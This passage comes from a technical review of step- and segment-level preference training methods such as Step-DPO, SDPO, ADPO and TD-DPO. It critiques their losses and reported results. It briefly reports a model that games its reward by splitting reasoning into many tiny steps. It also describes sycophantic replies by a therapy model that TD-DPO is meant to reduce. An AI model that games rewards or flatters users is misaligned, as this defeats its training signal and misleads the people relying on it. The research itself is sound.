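The last two rows use the Step-DPO models that Lai and colleagues released, and they confirm the original gains of 1.2 and 1.0 points. On these models, Full-Step-DPO leads by only 0.3 and 0.5 points. Its lead is wider in the first two rows, where Xu and colleagues trained the Step-DPO models themselves on the public Step-DPO data. Lai and colleagues had used neither model, so the corrections in the data did not come from the models being trained, which should put Step-DPO at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues also ran two harder tests, of 385 and 272 problems. Step-DPO lowered the score in five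 of eight cases, while Full-Step-DPO raised it in seven.

DPO's collapse on Qwen2-7B contrasts with the slight improvement Lai and colleagues saw from DPO on the same model. Xu and colleagues list a β of 0.05, a much weaker constraint than the 0.4 in the earlier work. The collapse may therefore have more to do with the settings than with comparing whole solutions.

The step weights may also contribute little. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so no step can have more than $e^{0.5}$ (about 1.65) times the weight of another in the same solution. In one of their examples, a model adds the price of CDs that the buyer decided not to buy. The scorer gives that step 0.30 and the correct step before it 0.94. In a dispreferred solution, the wrong step would get only about 1.4 times the weight of the correct one, and training would lower the probability of both.

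Xu and colleagues find that accuracy falls when γ is too small or too large, which suggests that the scores help. But the formula also stops long solutions from counting for more than short ones, which could explain part of the advantage over DPO. As γ approaches zero, each of $K$ steps gets a weight of $1/K$, whereas in DPO each has a weight of 1.

### Harder problems and longer solutions

By 2026, researchers were using step-level preference training as one of several stages. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts with it, then trains the model to correct its own steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ends with Step-DPO, after the model has learned to choose a strategy and carry it out. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes similar methods for agents that act over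 many steps. Other work still uses the first error but trains without the DPO loss.

One reason to look for alternatives is that Step-DPO can correct a solution only if the model can finish the problem from the correct steps. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, tested this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They let it continue from different starting points, with 32 attempts each:

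| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 |
| Correct steps before the error | 31 |
| Correct steps and the original error | 29 |
| Correct steps and a proposed replacement | 80 |
| The same, but proposed without a reference solution | 47 |

Sampling from the correct steps, as Step-DPO does, would have produced a replacement for fewer than a tenth of these problems. Yang and colleagues instead show the model a reference solution and ask it to find the first error in its own solution and write one better step. They discard replacements that contain the final answer. They report that the replacements raised the average success rate 22-fold, from 0.07%. But if each problem had 32 attempts, solving 29 problems requires a rate of at least 0.27%, so the counts in the table are safer to rely on.

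The model learns to imitate the correct steps and the replacement, without a rejected version for comparison. The resulting model solved 202 of 235 test problems at least once. A model trained without the correct steps solved 162, perhaps because it wrote different openings to which the replacements no longer applied. Adding the rest of the successful solution to the training lowered the count to 111. After further reinforcement learning, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems was nearly 14% higher than the original model's, although that gain reflects both stages of training.

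*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the position of the first error to set rewards in reinforcement learning. A correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. This method beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on three models, averaged over eight benchmarks. It reinforces the correct steps before an error, which Step-DPO leaves out of its loss.

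Liu and colleagues also tried to show that correct openings are valuable on their own. On 8 of 30 competition questions, the model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once in up to 1,024 attempts that continued from the correct part of a failed one. But when Yang and colleagues allowed 32 attempts from each starting point, they found no benefit from the correct steps alone.

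### What counts as the first error

All these methods depend on locating the error, which was manageable for the short, numbered solutions of 2024. Yang and colleagues found that over 60% of first errors in their model's solutions came after step 50. They treated each paragraph as a step and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the errors, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy. If the judge marks an error too early, Step-DPO lowers the probability of a correct step. If it marks an error too late, both versions of the step follow a flawed prefix. The comparison is still fair, but the preferred version may be a step that repairs the earlier mistake.

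The model can also exploit how a program divides solutions into steps. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first error, their model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text into the rewarded part. They reduced the problem by not rewarding the last stretch before the error.

Even with an accurate judge, "right" and "wrong" don't cover every step. A correct calculation may belong to an approach that can't solve the problem, so the solution fails without containing a false statement. For this reason, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* warns against using Step-DPO before the model has learned to choose a suitable strategy. A wrong step can also lead to the right answer if the model notices and corrects the mistake later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model look for such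 corrections and relabel the original step as incorrect.

These repairs also undermine the assumption that nothing after the first error is worth learning from. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels later steps as correct if they fix the mistake or start afresh rather than build on it. If the model in the shopping example had written "12 + 30 is 42, not 32" as step 4, Step-DPO would have ignored that useful correction. Yang and colleagues defend stopping at the first error by arguing that a corrected solution will probably take a different path, so later corrections may never be needed. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the error, but stopping there doesn't teach a model to recover from one.

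### One correction or a label for every step

SSPO gets many training pairs from each prompt, while Step-DPO gets one from each failed solution. Subtitles allow more pairs because line 20 can be good even if line 19 is bad. Step-DPO stops at the first error, so it avoids labeling later steps, where it isn't clear what a label should mean. In the shopping example, step 4 follows correctly from step 3 but leads to the wrong answer, so one judge could call it right and another wrong.

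Locating a single error can still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to learn. In Ren and Xie's worst case, learning from whole-solution labels may require about a million attempts for 20 steps with two choices each. If a judge points out the first error, every failure reveals the right choice at one more step, so 20 failures are enough. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for their rewards. In a simple tree of $H$ steps with few correct paths, learning from final answers takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while rewarding correct openings takes at most about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

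This advantage depends on trying again after each correction. Step-DPO collects its data once, from the initial model, so it rarely reaches the errors that would follow a corrected step. SSPO moves on to the next line after each choice, but Step-DPO keeps only continuations that end in the right answer, and these usually contain no further errors. The failed continuations Step-DPO discards could supply more pairs, each with its own first error.

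## Dialogues and agent runs compared over selected turns

A failed dialogue often contains no step that is wrong on its own. For example, a seller who refuses to lower the price has said nothing false, and whether the refusal was a mistake depends on the buyer's reply and what the seller says next. Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization (SDPO; Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares short stretches of conversation. Like Step-DPO, it restarts a failed attempt from a weak point, but it usually compares more than one of the model's turns.

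### From a weak turn to a pair of stretches

The conversations come from SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two language models play characters with private goals. GPT-4o grades each finished conversation. SDPO uses two of the grades, one for how fully a character achieved its goal (0 to 10) and one for the relationship between the characters (−5 to 5).

The model being trained, which Kong and colleagues call the agent, first imitates conversations by GPT-4-turbo. It then talks to a copy of itself and to GPT-4o, in scenarios that don't appear in the test. Conversations with a goal score below 7 are candidates for the losing side of a pair. GPT-4o reads each one and picks one of the agent's turns that mattered for the goal and could have been better. The agent and its partner then restart from just before that turn and finish the conversation five times. The best of the five becomes the winner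 if it beats the old conversation on either score. Otherwise, SDPO discards the old conversation.

GPT-4o then marks the part of the winner that explains its higher score, starting with the first turn that differs. SDPO takes the same number of turns from the loser, starting at the same point. Suppose an agent selling a bicycle says it can't go below €200. The buyer says he will keep looking, and the agent asks him to think it over. In the new conversation, the agent offers €180 for collection today, the buyer asks about the lock, and the agent includes it. The pair consists of those three turns from each conversation, without the greetings before or the goodbyes after.

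This is also the typical length. Of the 1,019 training pairs, 89% have stretches of three turns. A stretch starts and ends with the agent, so three turns contain two by the agent and one by its partner. Only the agent's turns enter the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k} \big[ \rho(y_t^w \mid h_t^w) - \rho(y_t^l \mid h_t^l) \big] \Big).$$

Here $y_t$ is the agent's turn in round $t$ and $h_t$ is its prefix, the conversation up to that turn. The sum runs from round $e$, which contains the weak turn, to the last round of the stretch. When each side has a single turn, the loss is the same as Step-DPO's.

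### One normalising term or one per turn

Two earlier methods compare complete runs. *Trial and Error* (2024) introduces one of them, Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which pairs an agent's failed run with an expert's run. It applies whole-sequence DPO to the agent's actions and leaves out the text the environment returns. Song, Yin and colleagues tested ETO on online shopping, simulated science experiments and simulated household tasks. On unfamiliar science tasks, the average reward rose from 53.0 to 65.0 out of 100.

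ETO treats a complete run as one response. Its normalising term depends only on the instruction, like $Z(x)$ in ordinary DPO, so it cancels regardless of how many turns each run has.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from a different penalty. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the agent reaches a certain history and takes a certain action there. If $d(h, y)$ is that frequency, the reward for a single turn is

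$$r(h,y) = \beta \log \frac{d^*(h,y)}{d_{\text{ref}}(h,y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

$Z$ is now the same for every history, but each turn adds a $\beta \log Z$ term. If the winner has six turns and the loser four, two of these terms remain uncancelled. DMPO removes them by dividing each run's discounted total by the sum of its discounts, so that each run contributes exactly one $\beta \log Z$. SDPO keeps the numbers of turns equal, so the terms cancel without rescaling.

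DMPO's loss also gives more weight to early turns. In a run of three turns with a discount factor of 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Kong and colleagues object that DMPO applies the discount twice and doesn't justify dividing by length. But their own derivation of the SDPO loss has a gap. The chance of reaching a history depends on every action that led to it, so the ratio for the third turn also contains the log-ratios of the first two. Adding up the rewards for a stretch with three agent turns would therefore give the turns weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the published SDPO loss weights them equally.

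Another difficulty is that DMPO and SDPO both start from a formula for $d^*$ that an agent may be unable to match. Shi and colleagues concede this, because each history contains the ones before it, so an agent can't reach turn 3 of a run more often than it reached turn 2. They describe DMPO as a good approximation.

The continuation values from the earlier derivation support SDPO's simple sum better. If the partner's replies are predictable, adding up the agent's turns in a stretch gives

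$$\beta \sum_t \rho^*(y_t \mid h_t) = \text{reward earned in the stretch} + V(\text{end}) - V(\text{start}).$$

Both stretches start from the same history, so $V(\text{start})$ cancels even if one has more turns than the other. Preference training in general therefore doesn't require equal lengths, although the occupancy formula does. But the stretches stop before the conversations do, and $V(\text{end})$ stays in the comparison, so the label should reflect how well each conversation can continue. SDPO's label does this roughly, because GPT-4o grades finished conversations.

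#### Luck in the partner's replies

Replies from a person or another language model are unpredictable. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) show that the sum then needs an extra term for luck, the difference between the future reward expected after each actual reply and the future reward expected before it. The term is zero when a code interpreter replies, since the same code gives the same output. For conversations, they conclude that a loss without this term is biased and can't lead to the best model.

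With probability at least 0.9, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances, one for each reply, so fewer replies allow less bias. Kong and colleagues make a similar argument against ETO, in which a winner may score higher because its partner was more agreeable. Starting from the weak turn gives the partner less room to behave differently, but the partner still speaks within the stretch and after it.

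Choosing the best of five conversations makes the label depend partly on luck again. Even if the new conversations were no better on average than the old one, the best of them would beat it five times out of six, ignoring ties. Going by the published counts, GPT-4o seems to have located a weak turn in 1,202 conversations, of which 1,019 (85%) yielded a winner. The old conversations also had low scores, some of which were probably due to bad luck that a second attempt would avoid. Passing the filter is therefore weak evidence that the agent's new turns were better. Holding several conversations from the end of each stretch and comparing their average scores would give a more reliable label.

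### Results on SOTOPIA

Kong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested it in 90 new scenarios. The table shows its scores in conversation with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o.

| Training | Turns compared | Goal, with itself | Relationship, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
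| DPO | weak turn | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| ETO | whole conversation | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
| DMPO | whole conversation | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 2.98 |
| SDPO | selected stretch | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

In this experiment, "DPO" means comparing two versions of one turn after a shared history, including for the DPO score of 7.95 quoted earlier beside ALPO's result. DPO is the only method here whose comparison is entirely like for like, and it gained the least. Kong and colleagues found that training on the weak turn hardly changed the relative probabilities of the turns after it, so an agent may learn to make a better offer without learning how to follow it up. Imitating the winning conversations, without any comparison, left the goal score at 7.76.

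SDPO also scored highest with Mistral-v0.3. When the model talked with a copy of itself, SDPO raised its goal score from 7.89 to 8.48, compared with 8.30 for ETO and 8.34 for DMPO. On the harder scenarios, SDPO raised Llama's score from 6.51 to 7.10. The agent talked more after SDPO, but it still outscored agents trained with the other multi-turn methods when the researchers stopped its conversations after ten turns.

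With GPT-4o as the partner, the lead over ETO is only 0.11 points on a ten-point scale, and each score comes from a single test. The experiment also relies too heavily on GPT-4o, which finds the weak turns, selects the stretches, takes part in some of the training conversations and grades the results. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs by hand. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of weak turn correct in 27.3 pairs, unclear in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. They often found the choice reasonable but couldn't tell whether it was the best one.

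Higher-scoring winners didn't necessarily make better training data. Conversations in which GPT-4-turbo played the agent scored higher than the agent's own, but training on them produced a goal score of only 8.11. Step-DPO likewise gained little from GPT-4's corrections.

#### Equal and unequal stretches

A further experiment varied how many turns SDPO compares:

| Turns from loser / winner | Goal, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o |
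|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 / 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 / 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Equal, length chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 / 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 / 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 / 1 and 5 / 3 | collapsed | collapsed |
| All remaining turns | 8.19 | 7.97 |

GPT-4o chose three turns for most pairs, so its advantage over a fixed length of three must come from the other 110 pairs or from chance.

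The last row shows the effect of a shared prefix more directly. Both conversations start from the shared history, as in SDPO, but the loss covers everything up to the end. The result is slightly worse than the 8.29 for ETO, in which the conversations share only the scenario. A longer shared history therefore did not improve the result by itself, and SDPO's gain appeared only once the ends were cut off and the lengths made equal. The comparison isn't exact, because starting from scratch tends to produce winners with higher scores.

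The number of agent turns explains why training collapsed only when the losing stretch was longer. Kong and colleagues blame the failures with unequal lengths on the leftover copies of $\beta \log Z$, but a leftover constant doesn't explain that asymmetry. When the losing stretch has three turns and the winning stretch has one, the loser has two agent turns and the winner one. If every agent turn's log-ratio falls by 10, the loser's total falls by 20 and the winner's by 10, so at SDPO's β of 0.1 the margin rises by 1. The model can therefore reduce its loss by making every agent turn less likely, and nothing stops this from continuing until it produces nonsense. When the winning stretch is longer, the model can reduce its loss by making every agent turn more likely, which has a limit because no probability can exceed one.

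An experiment by Shi and colleagues fits this explanation. They grouped losing runs on the science tasks by length and trained Mistral-7B on equal numbers from each group. DPO's results fell quickly as the losing runs grew longer, while DMPO's held up. DMPO's weights limit how much the extra turns can add to the total, which would help even if the theory behind them is wrong.

DMPO's advantage elsewhere is less certain. On familiar science tasks, DMPO scored 72.4 and ETO scored 68.5 in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but Song and colleagues had reported 73.8 for ETO with the same base model.

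*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to turns to which the reference model assigns low probability, regardless of how early they come. In one failed run, the reference model's confidence was lowest at turns 10 and 11, where the agent went wrong. Adding these weights to DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on familiar science tasks from 69.1 to 72.3, but changed the other three scores by less than a point.

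### The mismatch that remains

SDPO compares the first turn of each stretch after the same history, but from the second turn on, the histories differ again. In the bicycle sale, the agent says "think it over" after refusing, when the buyer is about to leave, while it offers the lock after giving a discount, when the buyer is interested. Training makes "think it over" less likely after the refusal, but a better agent would seldom refuse. The model learns little about whether the phrase would be a mistake after a discount.

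In a stretch of three turns, one of the agent's two turns has a shared prefix, whereas in ETO every turn after the first difference lacks one. SDPO shortens the mismatch but doesn't remove it. As in whole-sequence DPO, the totals can be compared fairly, apart from the luck in the partner's reply, but they don't show which of the agent's two turns deserves the credit. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that taking equal numbers of turns can also put a harmless turn in the losing stretch or leave a bad one out.

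Keeping the winner's history and sampling competing replies at each important turn removes the rest of the mismatch. The simplified ALPO did so on this benchmark, where neither method had a clear advantage.

### Phone agents whose runs have different lengths

SDPO can cut two stretches to the same number of turns because a conversation alternates between speakers, but an agent that operates a phone may need extra steps to do a task in the way its user prefers. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with two types of user. A privacy-first user refuses optional permissions and clears traces afterwards, while a utility-first user accepts the defaults to save time. Annotators carried out each of 151 tasks both ways. The agent's prompt includes the type of user, and this determines which of the two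 runs is preferred.

Their method, Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization (TIPO), first lines the runs up. A language model helps to find where they diverge, a person checks the result, and a placeholder called "no_action" fills the gaps in the shorter run. A simple task might look like this:

| Position | Privacy-first run | Utility-first run | Trains the model for a privacy-first user | Trains the model for a utility-first user |
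|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open browser | open browser | no | no |
| 2 | turn on private mode | no_action | yes | no |
| 3 | open link | open link | no | no |
| 4 | refuse tracking | accept tracking | yes | yes |
| 5 | clear history | no_action | yes | no |

Each position has its own loss,

$$-\log \sigma(m_t\, \alpha_t\, z_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta s_t}{\Delta_{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)^{\gamma},$$

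where $z_t$ is the segment margin. The weight $\alpha_t$ depends on $\Delta s_t$, the difference between the two steps' scores under a set of rules about privacy. Clipping keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. If the largest possible difference is 4 and γ is 1, a difference of 4 gives a weight of 1 and a difference of 1 gives 0.25. Two steps with equal scores get a weight of 0, so opening the link at position 3 adds nothing to the gradient. This avoids a trap from the two-line subtitle example, in which a separate loss for identical lines after different prefixes set a target that no good model could meet.

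The padding gate $m_t$ is 0 when the preferred step is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. Without it, the model would learn to write "no_action". With the gate, the model still learns to turn on private mode for a privacy-first user, but the loss doesn't directly train it to skip that step for a utility-first user, who wants it skipped.

Lining up the runs doesn't give them a shared prefix either. After position 2, one browser is in private mode and the other isn't, but the published loss conditions both steps on a single context. If that context comes from the preferred run, the comparison is fair, but the dispreferred step may involve a button that isn't on the screen. If each step keeps its own context, TIPO combines separate losses with different prefixes, the combination the dubbing experiment left out.

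Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that can read screenshots:

| Training | Steps matching the reference run | Compliance | Tasks with clearly different runs for the two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 65.17% | 36.86 | 59.26% |
| DPO | 65.34% | 31.94 | 59.26% |
| TIPO without step weights | 65.26% | 35.52 | 59.26% |
| TIPO without padding gate | 65.59% | 38.93 | 62.96% |
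| TIPO | 65.60% | 46.22 | 66.67% |

Compliance measures how much of the behaviour each user wants appears in the agent's runs, compared with the annotators' runs. TIPO raised it considerably, while DPO lowered it. The step weights contributed more than the gate. Similarly, in ALPO, choosing the informative lines mattered most. DPO and every version of TIPO matched about the same share of steps as supervised training did, so the agent didn't become more capable generally.

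The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably had only 27 tasks, with 18 successes for TIPO and 16 for DPO. The gate's effect on unwanted steps is also unclear, because the ablation doesn't report scores for these steps for TIPO without the gate. For utility-first users, TIPO took far fewer protective steps than DPO (15.71 against 46.67), even though the gate removes direct training against extra steps. For privacy-first users, TIPO took more of the convenient but risky steps (29.63 against 14.81).

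At position 4, an annotator could have recorded both choices from the same screen. Such pairs would need no placeholders, and both versions of the step would share a prefix.

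## Methods that leave each response on its own prefix

Sampling both versions of a segment from a shared prefix is laborious. SSPO, for instance, generates 20 candidates for every subtitle line and times each one. Several methods avoid this step by using ordinary pairs of complete responses, where each part follows the earlier text of its own response, and changing only the loss. HiPO and Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) split the loss into separate comparisons, while three others keep a single comparison and give some tokens more weight than others. All five beat whole-sequence DPO on at least some tests, so a shared prefix isn't necessary to improve on it.

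### Separate losses for the parts of an answer

Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, divide the answer to a mathematical question into a restatement of the question with useful context, the planning and reasoning, and the final answer. Their pairs come from Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. GPT-4.1 rewrites both answers of each pair into this form, with instructions to keep the preferred one better. The loss is

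$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HiPO}} = -\sum_{k} w_k \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho(y_k^w \mid p_k^w) - \rho(y_k^l \mid p_k^l)] \big),$$

where $k$ runs over the three parts and then, in a fourth term, the complete response. The weights $w_k$ let a developer choose what to emphasise. One setting gives 0.60 to the restated question, 0.15 each to the planning and the answer, and 0.10 to the complete response.

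Kachroo and colleagues write the probability of each part as if it depended only on the prompt, but they compute it from token probabilities that each depend on everything earlier in the same response. So only the two restated questions share a prefix. The two plans follow different restatements, and the two answers follow different restatements and plans.

If this mismatch does harm, training on the restated question alone should work best, and training on the answer alone worst. Kachroo and colleagues trained two models on each part separately. They also trained on all the parts in three stages, first emphasising the restated question, then the planning, then both. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four sets of mathematics problems. It leaves out a fifth set, AIME24, because that set has only 30 problems and its scores jumped by up to 11 points.

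| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Restated question only | +6.3 | −0.6 |
| Planning only | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Answer only | −7.0 | −1.6 |
| All parts, after stage 1 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| All parts, after stage 2 | +4.5 | +0.7 |
| All parts, after stage 3 | +5.6 | 0.0 |

The order is as predicted for both models, although for Llama the differences are small and all three parts lowered accuracy. Including AIME24 makes planning Llama's best part, because its score on those 30 problems rose from 7.3% to 18.3%. Adding later stages helped Qwen but erased most of Llama's early gain.

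A model also learns different things from each part, which could produce the same order even if the prefixes did no harm. For example, a model trained only on final answers gets no direct practice in the reasoning that leads to them. The 512-token limit on sequences may also have cut off the ends of longer answers.

The comparison with DPO is even less clear, because the DPO run used the original Stack Exchange answers while HiPO used GPT-4.1's rewrites. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from better text. Running whole-sequence DPO on the rewritten answers would separate the effect of the text from that of the training method. Kachroo and colleagues list an ablation that merges the parts into a single preference score, but publish no results for it.

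### A comparison at every token

HiPO's parts have at least a recognisable counterpart in the other response. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, pair up pieces purely by position, down to single tokens. In terms of segment margins, ADPO moves the sum from inside σ to outside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(m_i).$$

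This combines separate losses with separate prefixes, like the run missing from the dubbing experiment, although ADPO has no separate judgment of each piece.

To derive the loss, Oi and colleagues assign a reward to each prefix instead of only to the complete response. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to each pair of matching pieces and multiply the resulting probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

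However, the product is the probability that one response wins every piece, not the probability that it wins a single overall judgment. If each response has two pieces and both margins are zero, the formula gives each response a 25% chance of winning, and the remaining 50% covers cases in which each wins one piece. ADPO thus treats a preference for the whole response as a preference for every piece of it. The earlier estimate for sets of 35 subtitle lines suggests that real pairs are rarely so one-sided.

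#### What the theory justifies

Oi and colleagues prove that any reward for a whole response can be divided among its pieces, and that some language model has log-ratios that match the pieces' rewards up to a shift that depends on the prefix. The shift doesn't affect the choice of next token, because all the options follow the same prefix. But ADPO's loss compares pieces that follow different prefixes, so their shifts don't cancel.

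In the earlier two-line example, the shifts for the second line are the continuation values after A and B. Because these values differ, the ADPO formula predicts that a judge would prefer the short line after A 64% of the time, even though the short line after B is equally good.

The paper also states that ADPO preserves DPO's ideal solution, which is true if each piece's reward already includes its effect on later pieces. If the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, the ideal model under the paper's formula writes A 73% of the time. The best model writes A 61% of the time, because A tends to lead to a long second line. The theory therefore shows that a suitable division of the reward exists, but not that a single label on the whole response provides it.

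The paper's distinction between two measures of length is more useful. Token length is the number of tokens in a response, and feedback length is the number of separate comparisons in the loss. DPO has a feedback length of one, however long the response. ADPO can use any number, either by cutting both responses into windows of the same size or by dividing each into the same number of roughly equal pieces. Dividing each response into three, for example, pairs the 100-token pieces of a 300-token response with the 200-token pieces of a 600-token response.

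#### Why smaller pieces helped

Oi and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used to test Step-DPO. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Comparisons per response | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 64.4 | 77.0 | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 76.9 | 88.0 | 68.6 |
| 128 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 89.2 | 69.8 |
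| 256 | 68.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 70.0 |
| One per token | 66.4 | 78.1 | 88.5 | 70.4 |

With 256 pieces, accuracy on MATH500 also rose by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The standard deviations over three training runs were all below 0.75 points, so the gains are probably not due to chance. The slowest version of ADPO took only 5.7% longer to train than DPO.

Cutting responses into smaller pieces generally gave better results, even though it creates more comparisons between texts with different prefixes. The researchers suggest that cutting a response into only a few pieces may create unnatural breaks. But pairing the 57th token of one solution with the 57th token of another is no more natural, so fairer comparisons probably don't explain the gain.

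A better explanation is that the separate losses continue to train the model after DPO's shared weight has shrunk. The first update is the same in both methods, however the responses are divided, so the methods differ only after that.

The main experiments used a β of 1.0, higher than in the original DPO experiments, which makes this difference larger. At 1.0, a gap of 5 between the two responses' log-ratios reduces DPO's weight to 0.007. Lowering β to 0.5 raised DPO's score with Qwen to 87.9%, only about three problems behind ADPO. But with Llama and DeepSeek, DPO did slightly worse at 0.5 and ADPO kept a clear lead. The researchers didn't test smaller values.

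The 256-piece version also leaves some pieces empty when a response has fewer than 256 tokens, as many GSM8K solutions probably do. A response of 128 tokens, for example, fills only every second piece. When a token has an empty counterpart, the loss compares its log-ratio with zero, which raises the token's probability in a preferred response and lowers it in a dispreferred one. Some of ADPO's training may therefore not compare two pieces of text.

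ADPO also improved general conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a fixed competitor's, Llama's length-corrected win rate was 40.3% with DPO and 45.8% with ADPO. But SimPO, one of the losses tried inside ALPO, reached 44.7% with one comparison per response, so most of this gain is possible without separate losses.

### Pairs that differ in a few words

Another way to reduce the mismatch without resampling is to make the two responses nearly identical. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Step-DPO) does this to reduce sycophancy in a model that conducts therapy dialogues with autistic children. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may praise a child's wrong answer or follow the child off topic. When a child in one test dialogue said that excavators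 have wings, the model agreed and asked a follow-up question.

To build the pairs, GPT-4.1 replaces a child's last reply in a therapy dialogue with a wrong or evasive one, and a therapy model responds. If the response is sycophantic, it becomes the dispreferred version, and GPT-4.1 edits it as little as possible to make the preferred one. If the response is sound, GPT-4.1 edits it to make it sycophantic. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training.

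Suppose the two replies are "Well, that's right. What colour is it?" and "Well, not quite. What colour is it?" The word "Well" has the same prefix in both, so its log-ratios cancel exactly. The words "that's right" and "not quite" also begin from a shared prefix. Only the question follows different text, and the mismatch in its margin is the difference in continuation value between the two prefixes. This difference is small if the edit has little effect on how the reply can continue.

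Even a small edit, such as changing "yes" to "no", may alter everything that should come next. The training pairs are also less alike than the idea of small edits suggests. Their average similarity, based on the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, was 37%. It was 47% for factual errors and 26% for evasive replies, where the therapist has to return to the original topic. The replies averaged only 13 to 16 Chinese characters, so even a short edit changes much of the text.

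TD-DPO then adds weights. It finds the text that the two replies share and multiplies the log-probabilities of shared tokens in the dispreferred reply by 0.5 and those of the differing tokens by 2. The tokens of the preferred reply keep a weight of 1. An expert judged what share of replies to 182 test dialogues were free of sycophancy:

| Base model | Supervised only | DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
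| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 60.4% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 64.8% | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 87.9% | 92.9% |

Ordinary DPO on the same pairs already achieved most of the improvement. For Qwen, TD-DPO's lead over DPO was nine dialogues. When Lai and colleagues removed the instruction to edit as little as possible, the average similarity within pairs fell to 22%. The share of Qwen's replies that GPT-4.1 judged sound then fell from 86.8% to 84.1% with DPO and from 92.3% to 87.9% with TD-DPO. This fits the idea that similar pairs help, but the free rewrites were also longer, and the drops are only five and eight replies.

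#### The words after the edit

DPO's more visible fault in this experiment was that it made Qwen repeat itself. In one case, the model generated "What type of machine is it?" many times. The average reply grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and 4.1% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 1.0% after supervised training.

One variant gave shared tokens a weight of zero in both replies. Shared tokens before the first difference already cancel in ordinary DPO, so this change mainly removes the loss terms for identical tokens that follow different prefixes. Repetition fell to 0.45% and the average length to 9.3 tokens, while the share of sound replies rose slightly, from 86.8% to 87.9%.

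This experiment is the most direct evidence in this section that the mismatched terms can do harm, but it is not conclusive because the variant seems to have kept the double weight on differing words. The shared text may also include the marker that ends a reply. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of that marker after the dispreferred reply, which could teach the model not to stop. Lai and colleagues found that DPO made the marker less likely at the end of a good reply.

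They attribute TD-DPO's advantage to smaller updates on shared text. But because the weights apply only to the dispreferred reply, the shared opening no longer cancels. It has a weight of 1 in the preferred reply and 0.5 in the other, so training now makes it more likely. The researchers also tried the weights on both replies and on the preferred reply alone:

| Tokens with changed weights | Net weight on shared opening | Sound replies | Repetition |
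|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0 | 86.8% | 4.13% |
| Dispreferred reply (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 92.3% | 0.33% |
| Both replies | 0 | 90.1% | 1.41% |
| Preferred reply | −0.5 | 80.8% | 5.28% |

The version that pushes up the shared opening did best and the one that directly pushes it down did worst, which suggests that TD-DPO works partly by reinforcing text the two replies share. The net weight can't explain everything, since it is zero both for DPO and for the version with weights on both replies.

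### When both replies become less likely

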